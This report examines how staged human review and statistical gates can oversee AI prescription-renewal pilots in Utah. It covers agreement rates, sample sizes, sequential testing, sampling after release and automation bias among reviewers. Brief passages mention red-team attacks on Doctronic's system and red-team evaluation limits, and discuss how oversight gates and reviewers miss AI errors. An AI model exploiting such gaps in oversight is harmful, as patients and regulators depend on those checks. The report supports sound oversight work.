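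At the same percentages, the software would recommend renewal for 180 of 250 requests and escalate the other 70. The first physician would accept about 164 of the 180 recommendations and question 16. The second would accept about 11 of those 16, leaving about five that neither physician supported. The physicians would have been willing to renew about 22 of the 70 escalated requests straight away.

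The same 250 requests give several different agreement rates:

| What counts as agreement | Rate |
|---|---|
| Either physician accepts a recommended renewal | 97% |
| The first physician accepts a recommended renewal | 91% |
| The first physician agrees with the software's choice, whether renewal or escalation | about 85% |

If moving to the next stage required 95% agreement, the software would pass under the first definition and fail under the other two. A company that chooses the definition after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the software passes.

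The 97% figure is the weakest of the three as a measure of safety. The second physician read only the cases the first had doubts about, so her review could raise the rate but not lower it. She might also have questioned some of the 164 renewals the first physician accepted, but Doctronic would have to send her a random sample of those to find out. The 85% figure treats an unnecessary escalation as equal to a renewal that shouldn't have gone out. The contract sensibly calls for separate agreement rates on acceptances and denials.

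All three figures also depend on the information the software collected, because the physicians used it to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell, the software and the physician could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require Doctronic to have access to the patient's existing health record. The State of Utah's later slides for its medical licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, list improved requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

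The severity of the disagreements matters as much as their number. After about three months, Doctronic had rated the cases in which its software and its physicians differed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is expected while a physician signs every renewal, so it is weak evidence about the safety of phase two. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system did find potential weaknesses. The office also had no robust evidence yet that the pilot helped patients, because it had left most measurements of patient benefit for later phases.

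Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, because its physicians found many of the escalations too cautious. The state, however, welcomes overcaution in a new system, according to its data sheet. If Doctronic retunes the software during phase one, the cases its physicians have already reviewed are evidence about an older version. A well-written condition for moving to the next phase would specify whether the count of reviewed cases starts again.

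Doctronic's agreement also expires 12 months after its signing in October 2025, unless it is granted a single extension of up to 12 months. About nine months in, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies in the programme must submit an annual report by the end of the eleventh month, and can use it to request an extension or a change in the law. Doctronic therefore supplies much of the evidence for its own extension, which makes the independent review more valuable.

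### A numeric gate for psychiatric drugs

Utah set numerical thresholds in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, such as antidepressants, for patients who already take them. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before release, and the software's decisions must match the physician's in more than 98% of cases. Physicians review the next 1,000 after release, and the match must exceed 99%. Random monthly checks follow, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

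These thresholds allow at most four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. A stricter second gate is reasonable because nobody will check most renewals after it. Doctronic's software would have failed the 98% gate under every definition in the table.

But physicians might also fail Legion's gate, which allows four disagreements in 250 requests. According to the state's slides for the licensing board, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's software about as often as they agreed with each other. If two competent doctors differ on roughly one file in eleven, a doctor in the software's place would produce about 23 disagreements in 250 requests. Doctors may well differ less on the requests Legion's software handles, because its list of drugs is narrower than Doctronic's and it must escalate any patient who mentions suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

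If an AI system must reach a level of agreement that no doctor could reach before it moves to the next stage, reviewers come under pressure to agree with it and managers come under pressure to redefine agreement. An organisation that has measured how often its doctors disagree with each other can set the overall limit on disagreement near that rate. It can set a much stricter limit for dangerous errors, because competent doctors should rarely disagree about those.

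### The licensing board's objection

In April 2026 Utah's medical licensing board, which advises on the regulation of doctors, asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also objected to the idea behind the pilot, arguing that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient and that a patient who keeps renewing without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

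The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argues that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal in phase one. It adds that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. It also criticizes the board for making a recommendation outside a public meeting; 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

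The state had the better argument about the immediate danger, because a physician was signing every renewal and suspension would have protected patients from very little. But its reply doesn't settle the board's main objection, which is about the later phases. In phase three, at least 90% of renewals will happen without a physician seeing them. For that phase, the state relies on the software's questions about side effects and interactions, and on a requirement that patients still see a clinician at intervals.

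How much patients would lose depends on what happens now when they ask for a refill. Doctronic's proposal claims that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, the software's questions may be more thorough than current practice, and the board is comparing the software with an ideal. But the American College of Physicians, which also wrote to the board's chair, argues that a refill request can lead someone to notice a worsening illness. These claims can both be true, for different patients. Agreement rates can't show how often the software and ordinary refills each catch a worsening illness, but a trial comparing the two would.

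The board was right about consultation, and the state largely acted as if it agreed. The reply contains no claim that the board saw the plan before launch. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, asked for its help with about 40 new proposals, and taken drugs off Doctronic's list. The state's slides mention one removal, and there had been two by November, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

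### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health, which launched in Utah on 5 October 2026, was the first company to meet the licensing board before getting approval. A physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Nolla's software goes further than Doctronic's because it starts treatment, using photographs of the patient's face and a medical history to choose among eight creams and gels. To offset that independence, the pilot covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes pills, pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems.

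Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that two Utah-licensed physicians review every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the software sends out prescriptions and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10% each month. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the middle stage covers about 500 patients, which fits the other reports if he was including the first 100.

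| Pilot | Reviewed before release | All reviewed afterwards | Then sampled | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic: 191 common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | Reported; no threshold in the contract |
| Legion: psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random monthly sample | Above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla: eight acne creams and gels | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | Reported to the state |

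Having two physicians review each prescription is useful because, if they judge separately, Nolla will learn how often doctors disagree about acne, a figure Legion's gate lacked. Nolla will still have to decide in advance whether agreement means that both physicians accept the prescription or that either does. On Doctronic's results, requiring both to accept could have given at most 91% agreement.

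A hundred patients are too few to reveal rare harms. Nolla's pre-launch tests on more than 10,000 cases, which the adviser cites, measured how the software reads photographs and histories, not whether patients' skin got better. Weekly review also means a patient can use a bad prescription for several days before a physician sees it. With an acne gel, the likely result is redness or peeling, but a week could be far too long with one of the blood thinners on Doctronic's list. A stage plan that suits one pilot may therefore be reckless in another.

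Both companies already want to expand. Nolla is exploring birth control, and its adviser would like to include patients from the age of 13, while Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a provider substantially changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received. Treating a teenager with acne or a woman who wants contraception raises medical questions that were not tested with the first 100 adults, so each expansion needs its own first stage.

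Utah approved two more health pilots in October. August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, with prescribers checking refills before release at first and after release later on. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, which physical therapists will review in the first phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay reports that both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Doctronic's contract is vague about who makes that decision.

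### Test schemes in Britain and the European Union

Britain's two main schemes mostly help companies work within existing rules, whereas Utah waives rules for a limited time. In one of the British schemes, the AI Airlock, the medicines regulator works with makers of AI medical devices to find out what evidence their products need. A maker that takes part still needs approval by the ordinary route before it can sell its device, and the hospital that buys the device sets its own stages for deploying it. The regulator publishes reports on what it learned from the tests.

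The Financial Conduct Authority's AI Live Testing is for firms ready to try a system on real customers. The authority's staff and technical advisers discuss tests and safeguards with each firm, but the firm decides when to widen the system's use and remains responsible under the normal rules. The authority's publications focus on general lessons, so a customer of a participating bank would struggle to find out what the bank's system had to achieve before it reached her.

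The EU's AI Act gives regulators a more formal role. Under Article 57, a company and a national authority agree on a written plan for testing in a regulatory sandbox. The authority can suspend the tests if it finds a significant risk that the company can't reduce. A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act, but it must still compensate people it harms. The Act doesn't require the authority to approve each new stage, but the plan can.

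At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence when it seeks approval for the product. The public can read the report only if both the company and the authority agree. Utah is more open about individual products. It put the Doctronic contract, the board's complaint and its own reply online, so readers can see that the contract sets no numerical threshold for passing the first gate.

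## Calculating how many reviewed cases a stage needs

The clinic's gate requires 2,000 checked drafts with no serious missed interaction. A clean record is reassuring, but the true rate of such errors could still be above zero. The clinic can quickly calculate how high it could be.

### The rule of three

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* (2013) describes a hospital that runs short of beds with heart monitors and starts putting low-risk patients on ordinary wards. After six months and 100 such patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. If the true risk were 3%, each patient would have a 97% chance of avoiding one, and the chance that all 100 did would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. The hospital would have to be quite lucky to see that, so it can say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 3%. The same reasoning gives a rule for any number of cases:

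highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of clean cases

This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. It works well when there are more than about 30 cases.

| Clean cases | The error rate could still be up to | At 400 renewals a day, that is |
|---|---|---|
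| 100 | 3% | 12 errors a day |
| 250 | 1.2% | 5 a day |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 1 a day |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 3 in a five-day week |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | one every 25 days |

So 250 clean cases, the size of the first stage in two of Utah's pilots, can't rule out an error rate of one in a hundred. The clinic would need about 30,000 clean cases to rule out a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. Reviewing them at one minute each would take doctors 500 hours.

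The clinic should therefore first choose the rate it can tolerate, then calculate the number of cases from it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes this order for regulators and compares the first step to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. People have to debate the tolerable rate, but once they have agreed on it and a confidence level, they can calculate the sample size.

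A single error greatly increases the number of cases a stage needs. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many trials it takes to show, with 90% confidence, that a system fails less than 5% of the time: 45 with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. At 95% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7 after one error and 6.3 after two, so if reviewers find two errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 2.5%.

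The rule gives an upper limit, so using it as a best guess is a mistake. Suppose doctors make errors in 1% of renewals, and new software makes none in 250, which gives an upper limit of 1.2%. A manager who compares the two percentages will reject the software only because the clinic has tested it on too few renewals. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious figures can cause problems in later calculations, and recommends using everything already known about the risk, such as results from similar systems.

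The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. If 250 drafts come from 90 patients, and the software misreads a patient's record the same way each time, the clinic's evidence is worth closer to 90 cases than 250. Some harms also occur without the software. A study of the painkiller methoxyflurane planned for 1,250 patients, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none appeared. But the researchers expected about 16 cases anyway, so they added a comparison group of patients who hadn't had the drug. The clinic would need one too if it wanted to count fainting spells, which blood-pressure patients have no matter who renews their tablets.

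### When reviewers miss errors

A clinic never observes that there were no errors, only that its reviewers reported none. If they recognise half of the wrong drafts, an error rate of 2.4% looks to the clinic like 1.2%. The rule has to allow for the catch rate:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ (number of cases × catch rate)

If reviewers catch half of the errors, 250 cases without a reported error put the true error rate below 2.4%, and the clinic would need 500 such cases to bring that upper limit back to 1.2%.

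If a check has a catch rate of zero, no number of cases is enough. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its automatic gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human readers found 23 distinct defects. An AI judge had recorded many such faults, but its notes weren't connected to the gate. The gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so even 100,000 passed conversations would not have shown how well the chatbot took orders.

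The same reasoning gives the chance that a stage reveals a fault at all:

chance of at least one reported error = 1 − (1 − error rate × catch rate)^n

If 2% of cases contain errors and reviewers catch half of those errors, the chance of catching at least one in 250 cases is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. The table uses the same catch rate throughout.

| True error rate | 100 cases | 250 cases | 1,000 cases |
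|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 63% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 12% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |

Reviewers also object to drafts that were right, which pushes the reported rate up. If the clinic knows how often they do so, it can correct for both mistakes:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose reviewers catch half of all errors and wrongly object to 0.5% of correct drafts. If they report errors in 3% of drafts, the true error rate is about 5%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse, to convert the highest tolerable true error rate into a limit on reported errors. A clinic that tolerates a true error rate of 2% would have to set that limit at about 1.5%.

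To use the correction, the clinic has to measure the catch rate on a reasonable number of known errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI checker that looked for recommended items missing from a catalogue. For films, it had only three human-confirmed missing items on which to measure the checker's catch rate, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

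### What an agreement gate lets through

Many gates require a minimum rate of agreement with reviewers. Suppose the clinic requires 95% agreement over 100 cases, so the software passes with five disagreements or fewer. Software with a long-run agreement rate of 92% would average eight disagreements per 100 cases, but it would still pass by chance about 18% of the time. Software that should pass, with a long-run rate of 96%, would fail about 21% of the time.

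Reviewing more cases helps. With 400 cases and 20 permitted disagreements, the 92% system passes only about 1% of the time, and the 96% system fails about 13% of the time. If the clinic can review only 100 cases, it can lower the limit to, say, two disagreements, but it will then reject many good systems.

A gate that lets the software release renewals without review should be based only on the renewals the software would release. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) includes this condition in its method for choosing release rules. If the software escalates 70 of 250 requests, the clinic has 180 relevant cases. With no errors among them, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.7% instead of 1.2%.

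Even a precise agreement rate doesn't show how often a program is wrong. Suppose doctors get a yes-or-no decision right 90% of the time. A program that has learned to repeat all their mistakes agrees with them 100% of the time and is wrong in one case in ten. A program that is right 99% of the time agrees with them only about 89% of the time, because it differs from them on nearly every case they get wrong. The agreement gate would pass the worse program and reject the better one. To tell which program is better, the clinic needs a standard independent of the doctors and the programs, such as the pharmacist's blind check in a silent trial.

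### Weak groups inside a good average

Suppose doctors change 18 of 2,000 drafts, or 0.9%, which meets the clinic's 1% limit. Ten of the changes are among 1,900 blood-pressure renewals, and eight are among 100 renewals of diabetes drugs. The software passes even though it is wrong in 8% of the diabetes renewals.

The clinic has to apply the limit to each group that might behave differently. The rule of three works for groups too, but each group has fewer cases, so the upper bound on its error rate is higher. Doctronic's first stage averages about 28 patients per drug class, and after 28 clean cases the error rate in that class could still be about 10%. To get each of ten classes below 1.2%, the clinic needs 250 clean cases per class, or 2,500 in all. If it can't wait that long for a rare drug, it can keep prior review for that drug and move the common ones to the next stage.

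Reviewers' accuracy varies between groups too. The AI checker in the catalogue study was wrong about 2% of the time on films and 22% on Amazon products, so a single correction would have been wrong for both. A clinic can't assume that a doctor who spots wrong doses of a common tablet will do as well with an unfamiliar one.

### Looking at the results every week

A manager whose software has failed the 100-case gate will be tempted to try another 100 cases. The 92% system has an 18% chance of passing each attempt, so its chance of passing at least one of five is 1 − 0.82^5, or 63%. The result is similar if she checks a running total each day and stops as soon as it meets the pass mark.

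*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no real effect. The researchers ran a standard test, designed to give a false positive 5% of the time, after every ten respondents between the 100th and the 2,500th. In about 35% of simulations, the test gave a false positive at some point. Ramdas and Wang note in their textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) that a reader can't detect this from the data alone and has to know how the people who collected the data decided when to stop.

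The clinic has to let someone look at the results during a stage, so that they can halt it if it is dangerous. It can use a rule that accounts for repeated looks. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed one during the Second World War and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each case, the person using his test accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another case.

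The clinic first chooses an acceptable error rate, say 1%, and an unacceptable one, say 3%. It also decides how often it can tolerate wrongly rejecting or wrongly accepting the software, say 5% of the time for each. A wrong draft is three times as likely from a 3% system as from a 1% system, and a correct draft is slightly less likely (97% against 99%). The clinic multiplies these ratios together as the cases come in. It rejects the software if the product reaches 19, which is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, and accepts it if the product falls to 1/19.

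With these numbers, the test can be run as a running score. Each correct draft adds one point and each wrong one subtracts 54. The software passes if the score reaches +145 and fails if it reaches −145. It can therefore pass after 145 drafts with no errors or 200 with one, and it fails if three of the first 20 are wrong.

Testing a system with a true error rate of 1% takes roughly 300 cases on average, whereas a fixed-length test with the same risks takes a little over 500. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer cases on average to decide between two given rates. Hospitals can also use the method to monitor results. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* ran a version of it over 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It raised six alerts about a hospital's death rate in a given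 year, and the state's own reports had identified five.

Wald's test does not account for missed errors, because its 1% and 3% rates count only reported errors. The score also has to restart at zero when the provider changes the software.

### Sampling after release

Once the software renews prescriptions by itself, doctors read only some of them afterwards. Suppose they have time for 40 of the 400 each day, and they catch half of the errors they read. The simplest plan is a 10% random sample. On average, the number of wrong renewals that go out before a doctor catches one is:

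1 ÷ (share read × catch rate) = 1 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5) = 20

This formula doesn't include the error rate. A rarer error takes longer to find, but about 20 patients receive a wrong renewal whether the error is rare or common. The clinic should expect at least that many, because a doctor who finds one wrong renewal may not recognise a pattern.

The clinic can instead review more of the risky renewals. Suppose there are 40 of these a day, for instance because the patient takes a blood thinner. The table compares three ways to allocate the same 40 reviews. One fault makes 5% of the risky renewals wrong, or two a day, and the other makes 1% of the ordinary ones wrong, or 3.6 a day.

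| | Random | Weighted towards risk | 20 random, 20 risky only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky renewals read | 4 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Ordinary renewals read | 36 of 360 | 10 of 360 | 18 of 360 |
| Fault in risky renewals: days to first catch | 10 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Wrong renewals by then | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| Fault in ordinary renewals: days to first catch | 5.6 | 20 | 11 |
| Wrong renewals by then | 20 | 72 | 40 |

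The weighted sample is much better if the clinic has guessed correctly where the danger lies, but much worse otherwise. Splitting the readings keeps most of the gain from a correct guess, with about half the loss from a wrong one. A clinic that read only risky renewals would never find the fault in the ordinary ones. The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) has a formal condition that rules this out when an imperfect checker labels the cases: every true failure must have some chance of a proper audit.

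A weighted sample also gives a misleading error rate unless the clinic corrects for the weighting. If doctors find 12 errors in 600 risky renewals and 1 error in 200 ordinary ones over 20 days, the raw rate is 13 in 800, or 1.6%. But risky renewals are only a tenth of all renewals, so the true estimate is 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 0.65%. This estimate is imprecise because each ordinary renewal the doctors read represents 36. One more error among them would raise the estimate to 1.1%. If the clinic needs a reliable overall rate, such as for a regulator, it should calculate that rate from the random part of the sample.

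An AI checker can read everything while people audit a random share of its verdicts. Li and colleagues tried this on records of AI coding agents. Their method needed 896 human labels on average before it could stop, compared with 3,045 when people labelled every session. But it needed 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045. Before launch, the extra sessions take only computing time, but after release each one is a real case in which a person might have caught an error.

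### What a small stage can find

A stage of 100 or 250 cases works well for finding common faults. If a fault affects one patient in twenty, reviewers who miss half the errors still have a 92% chance of catching it at least once in 100 cases, and a doctor can review that many in less than two hours. Reviewers will usually find a swapped unit or an unread field in the record within the first week.

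A small stage with no observed harm is almost no evidence that rare harms are absent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well 520 clean test prompts distinguish a model that causes harm once in 1,000 prompts from one that causes harm once in 2,000. If the two were equally likely beforehand, the chance that it is the worse model falls from 50% to about 43%. Some kinds of failure may also not have appeared yet. In the coding-agent records, it took about 3,000 sessions to certify that the next one had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind. Coding agents can fail in many more ways than renewal software, so a clinic should need fewer cases to reach that threshold, but probably more than 250.

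Tests designed to provoke the harm are far more efficient. In one of Kaur's examples, an attack succeeds nine times in ten on a dangerous model and once in ten on a safe one. A single failed attack then gives about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 ordinary prompts that cause no harm. The clinic could test its software on invented patient records in which a pharmacist has hidden dangerous drug interactions. This would show whether the software misses them, but not how often such patients will come in.

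Fixed limits also reduce the number of cases needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that showing a program fails less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion clean runs by sampling alone, and that a proof covering most inputs leaves only the rest to sample. Suppose the clinic adds a simple dose ceiling that its programmers can prove correct, and the ceiling covers all requests except the 5% in which the dose is written inside a doctor's note. To keep dangerous doses below one in 10,000 overall, the clinic must show a rate below one in 500 among those remaining requests, which takes 1,500 clean cases instead of 30,000. At 20 such requests a day, collecting 1,500 would still take 75 days, so it would make sense to add past requests of the same kind.

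Li and colleagues concede that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from an event too rare to detect if the damage has no upper bound. If wrongly renewing a particular drug could kill a patient, and the clinic can neither block the error with a fixed rule nor collect tens of thousands of reviewed cases without an error, a doctor should keep signing every renewal of that drug, even if the software handles other drugs well.

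## Designing human review that catches errors

A doctor who signs every renewal protects patients only if she has time to read each draft. An organisation can work out how many reviewers that takes:

cases per reviewer per day = working minutes ÷ minutes per case

A reviewer who works seven hours a day and spends five minutes on each claim can check 84 claims a day. An agency whose software decides 5,000 claims a day therefore needs 60 reviewers, or nearly 70 to cover holidays and sick leave. That is far fewer than the 250 caseworkers who would otherwise decide the claims, so the agency can check every claim and still save money. Hiring only ten reviewers would save more, but each would have to check 500 claims a day, which leaves about 50 seconds per claim.

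Even with five minutes per claim, reviewing claims is hard to do well because errors are so rare. If the software gets 2% of claims wrong, the 84 claims a reviewer checks each day contain fewer than two errors on average. If she catches half of them, she correctly rejects less than one claim a day. After a few weeks, she will reasonably expect the next claim to be right.

### Cigna's sign-offs

The American insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It compares the test or treatment on a bill with a list of diagnoses that Cigna thinks justify it. The system is more than a decade old and is closer to a lookup table than to modern AI. If the bill doesn't match the list, a company doctor, called a medical director, has to sign the denial.

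In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, citing internal documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about 90 doctors working full time for the two months. The former executive who introduced PxDx told ProPublica that reviewing each denial individually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

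Cigna's own estimate for one nerve test suggests it had a financial reason not to open each claim file. By adding the test to the list, the company expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a doctor reviews, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, which is more than each refusal was expected to save.

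Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx speeds up approvals and affects only payment, because patients have already had the treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" in its formal answer to the lawsuit.

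The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because they signed. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejects the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". It adds that, on the patients' account, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

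At that stage the judge had to assume the allegations were true, so he did not decide how long the doctors actually spent. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead. Three of the six patients could not pursue those two claims, because Cigna's evidence showed PxDx hadn't handled their bills. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a timetable running to March 2027 just for arguments about whether the case can be a class action.

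### Wrong advice and expert reviewers

People with plenty of time also miss errors. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, affects experts too.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

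| Radiologists | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged over half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. A hospital can't use these percentages to predict its own catch rate, because the suggestions didn't come from a real product and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

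Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers gave one group error-free suggestions and inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's. NEJM Clinician reports that the second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describes a comparison between flawed and error-free advice, so the trial can't show whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better without AI.

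*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made a correct decision ten times as likely (presumably in terms of odds), while wrong advice lowered accuracy below the participants' unaided level. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

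Doctors may be more independent in ordinary work than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real consultations, where a chatbot helped some of the doctors. The researchers tried to tell from the clinical notes which consultations had involved the chatbot and did little better than chance, so the doctors evidently weren't copying its assessments wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors ignored the chatbot or it usually agreed with them, and similar notes don't show whether a doctor would catch a wrong assessment.

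### When a person improves on the machine

A reviewer who misses many errors is still worth having if she corrects more than she introduces. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*, so that results from different tests could be compared.

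On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, a small effect). If only accuracy mattered, using the better of the two alone would, on average, have been the better choice in these experiments.

The result depended heavily on which was better. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

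| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. This fits the bird and hotel figures well.

The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since become better than people at more tasks, so organisations may now be in the hotel-review position more often. A 2024 trial with 50 physicians was an early sign of this. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with a language model had a median score of 76% on written cases, against 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

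These averages aren't a good reason to abolish review in a hospital or benefits office. Most of the experiments measured overall performance, whereas a clinic might accept a few more trivial mistakes if its doctors caught a potentially fatal dose. A reviewer may also have information the software lacks, for instance from telephoning the patient.

Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but not when they wrote or created something (*g* = 0.19, not clearly different from zero). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task in advance so that the AI did just the parts it was good at. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to rely on. Vaccaro and colleagues think this approach deserves more research.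 An organisation can try it by sending reviewers the kinds of case in which they have outperformed the software in a blind comparison.

### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers can also get worse with time. Li and colleagues cite Bainbridge's "irony of automation," in which automating the routine cases gives operators less practice but leaves them the hardest exceptions.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to highlight polyps at the end of 2021. In a study published in 2025, researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

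That drop is worrying, but the study was observational, and it had no comparison group of centres that never got the AI. Patients or workloads may have changed between the two periods. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept it but searched less actively once they were used to seeing polyps highlighted, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

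To help doctors keep their skills, a clinic could rotate them, having each spend one day in ten deciding renewals from scratch and moving them off review before they start reviewing by habit. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Even if rotation does nothing for skill, the clinic would learn from the cases decided from scratch how its doctors judge renewals when no draft influences them.

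### What the reviewer sees, and when

Reviewers are less likely to simply adopt the software's answer if they write down their own first. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists were instructed to read each scan before looking at the AI's marks. The trial didn't test that instruction separately, so its good results don't show how much the order mattered.

Judging first also takes about as long as doing the work without software, so the clinic could hide the draft in only a random 20 of its 400 daily renewals. Suppose doctors agree with 99% of the drafts they see, but reach the same answer as the software in only 94% of the hidden cases. The five-point gap measures how much the drafts influence them. Some of that influence is helpful, since a draft can remind a doctor of a drug interaction she had forgotten, so a pharmacist should read the hidden cases in which the doctor and the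 software disagree.

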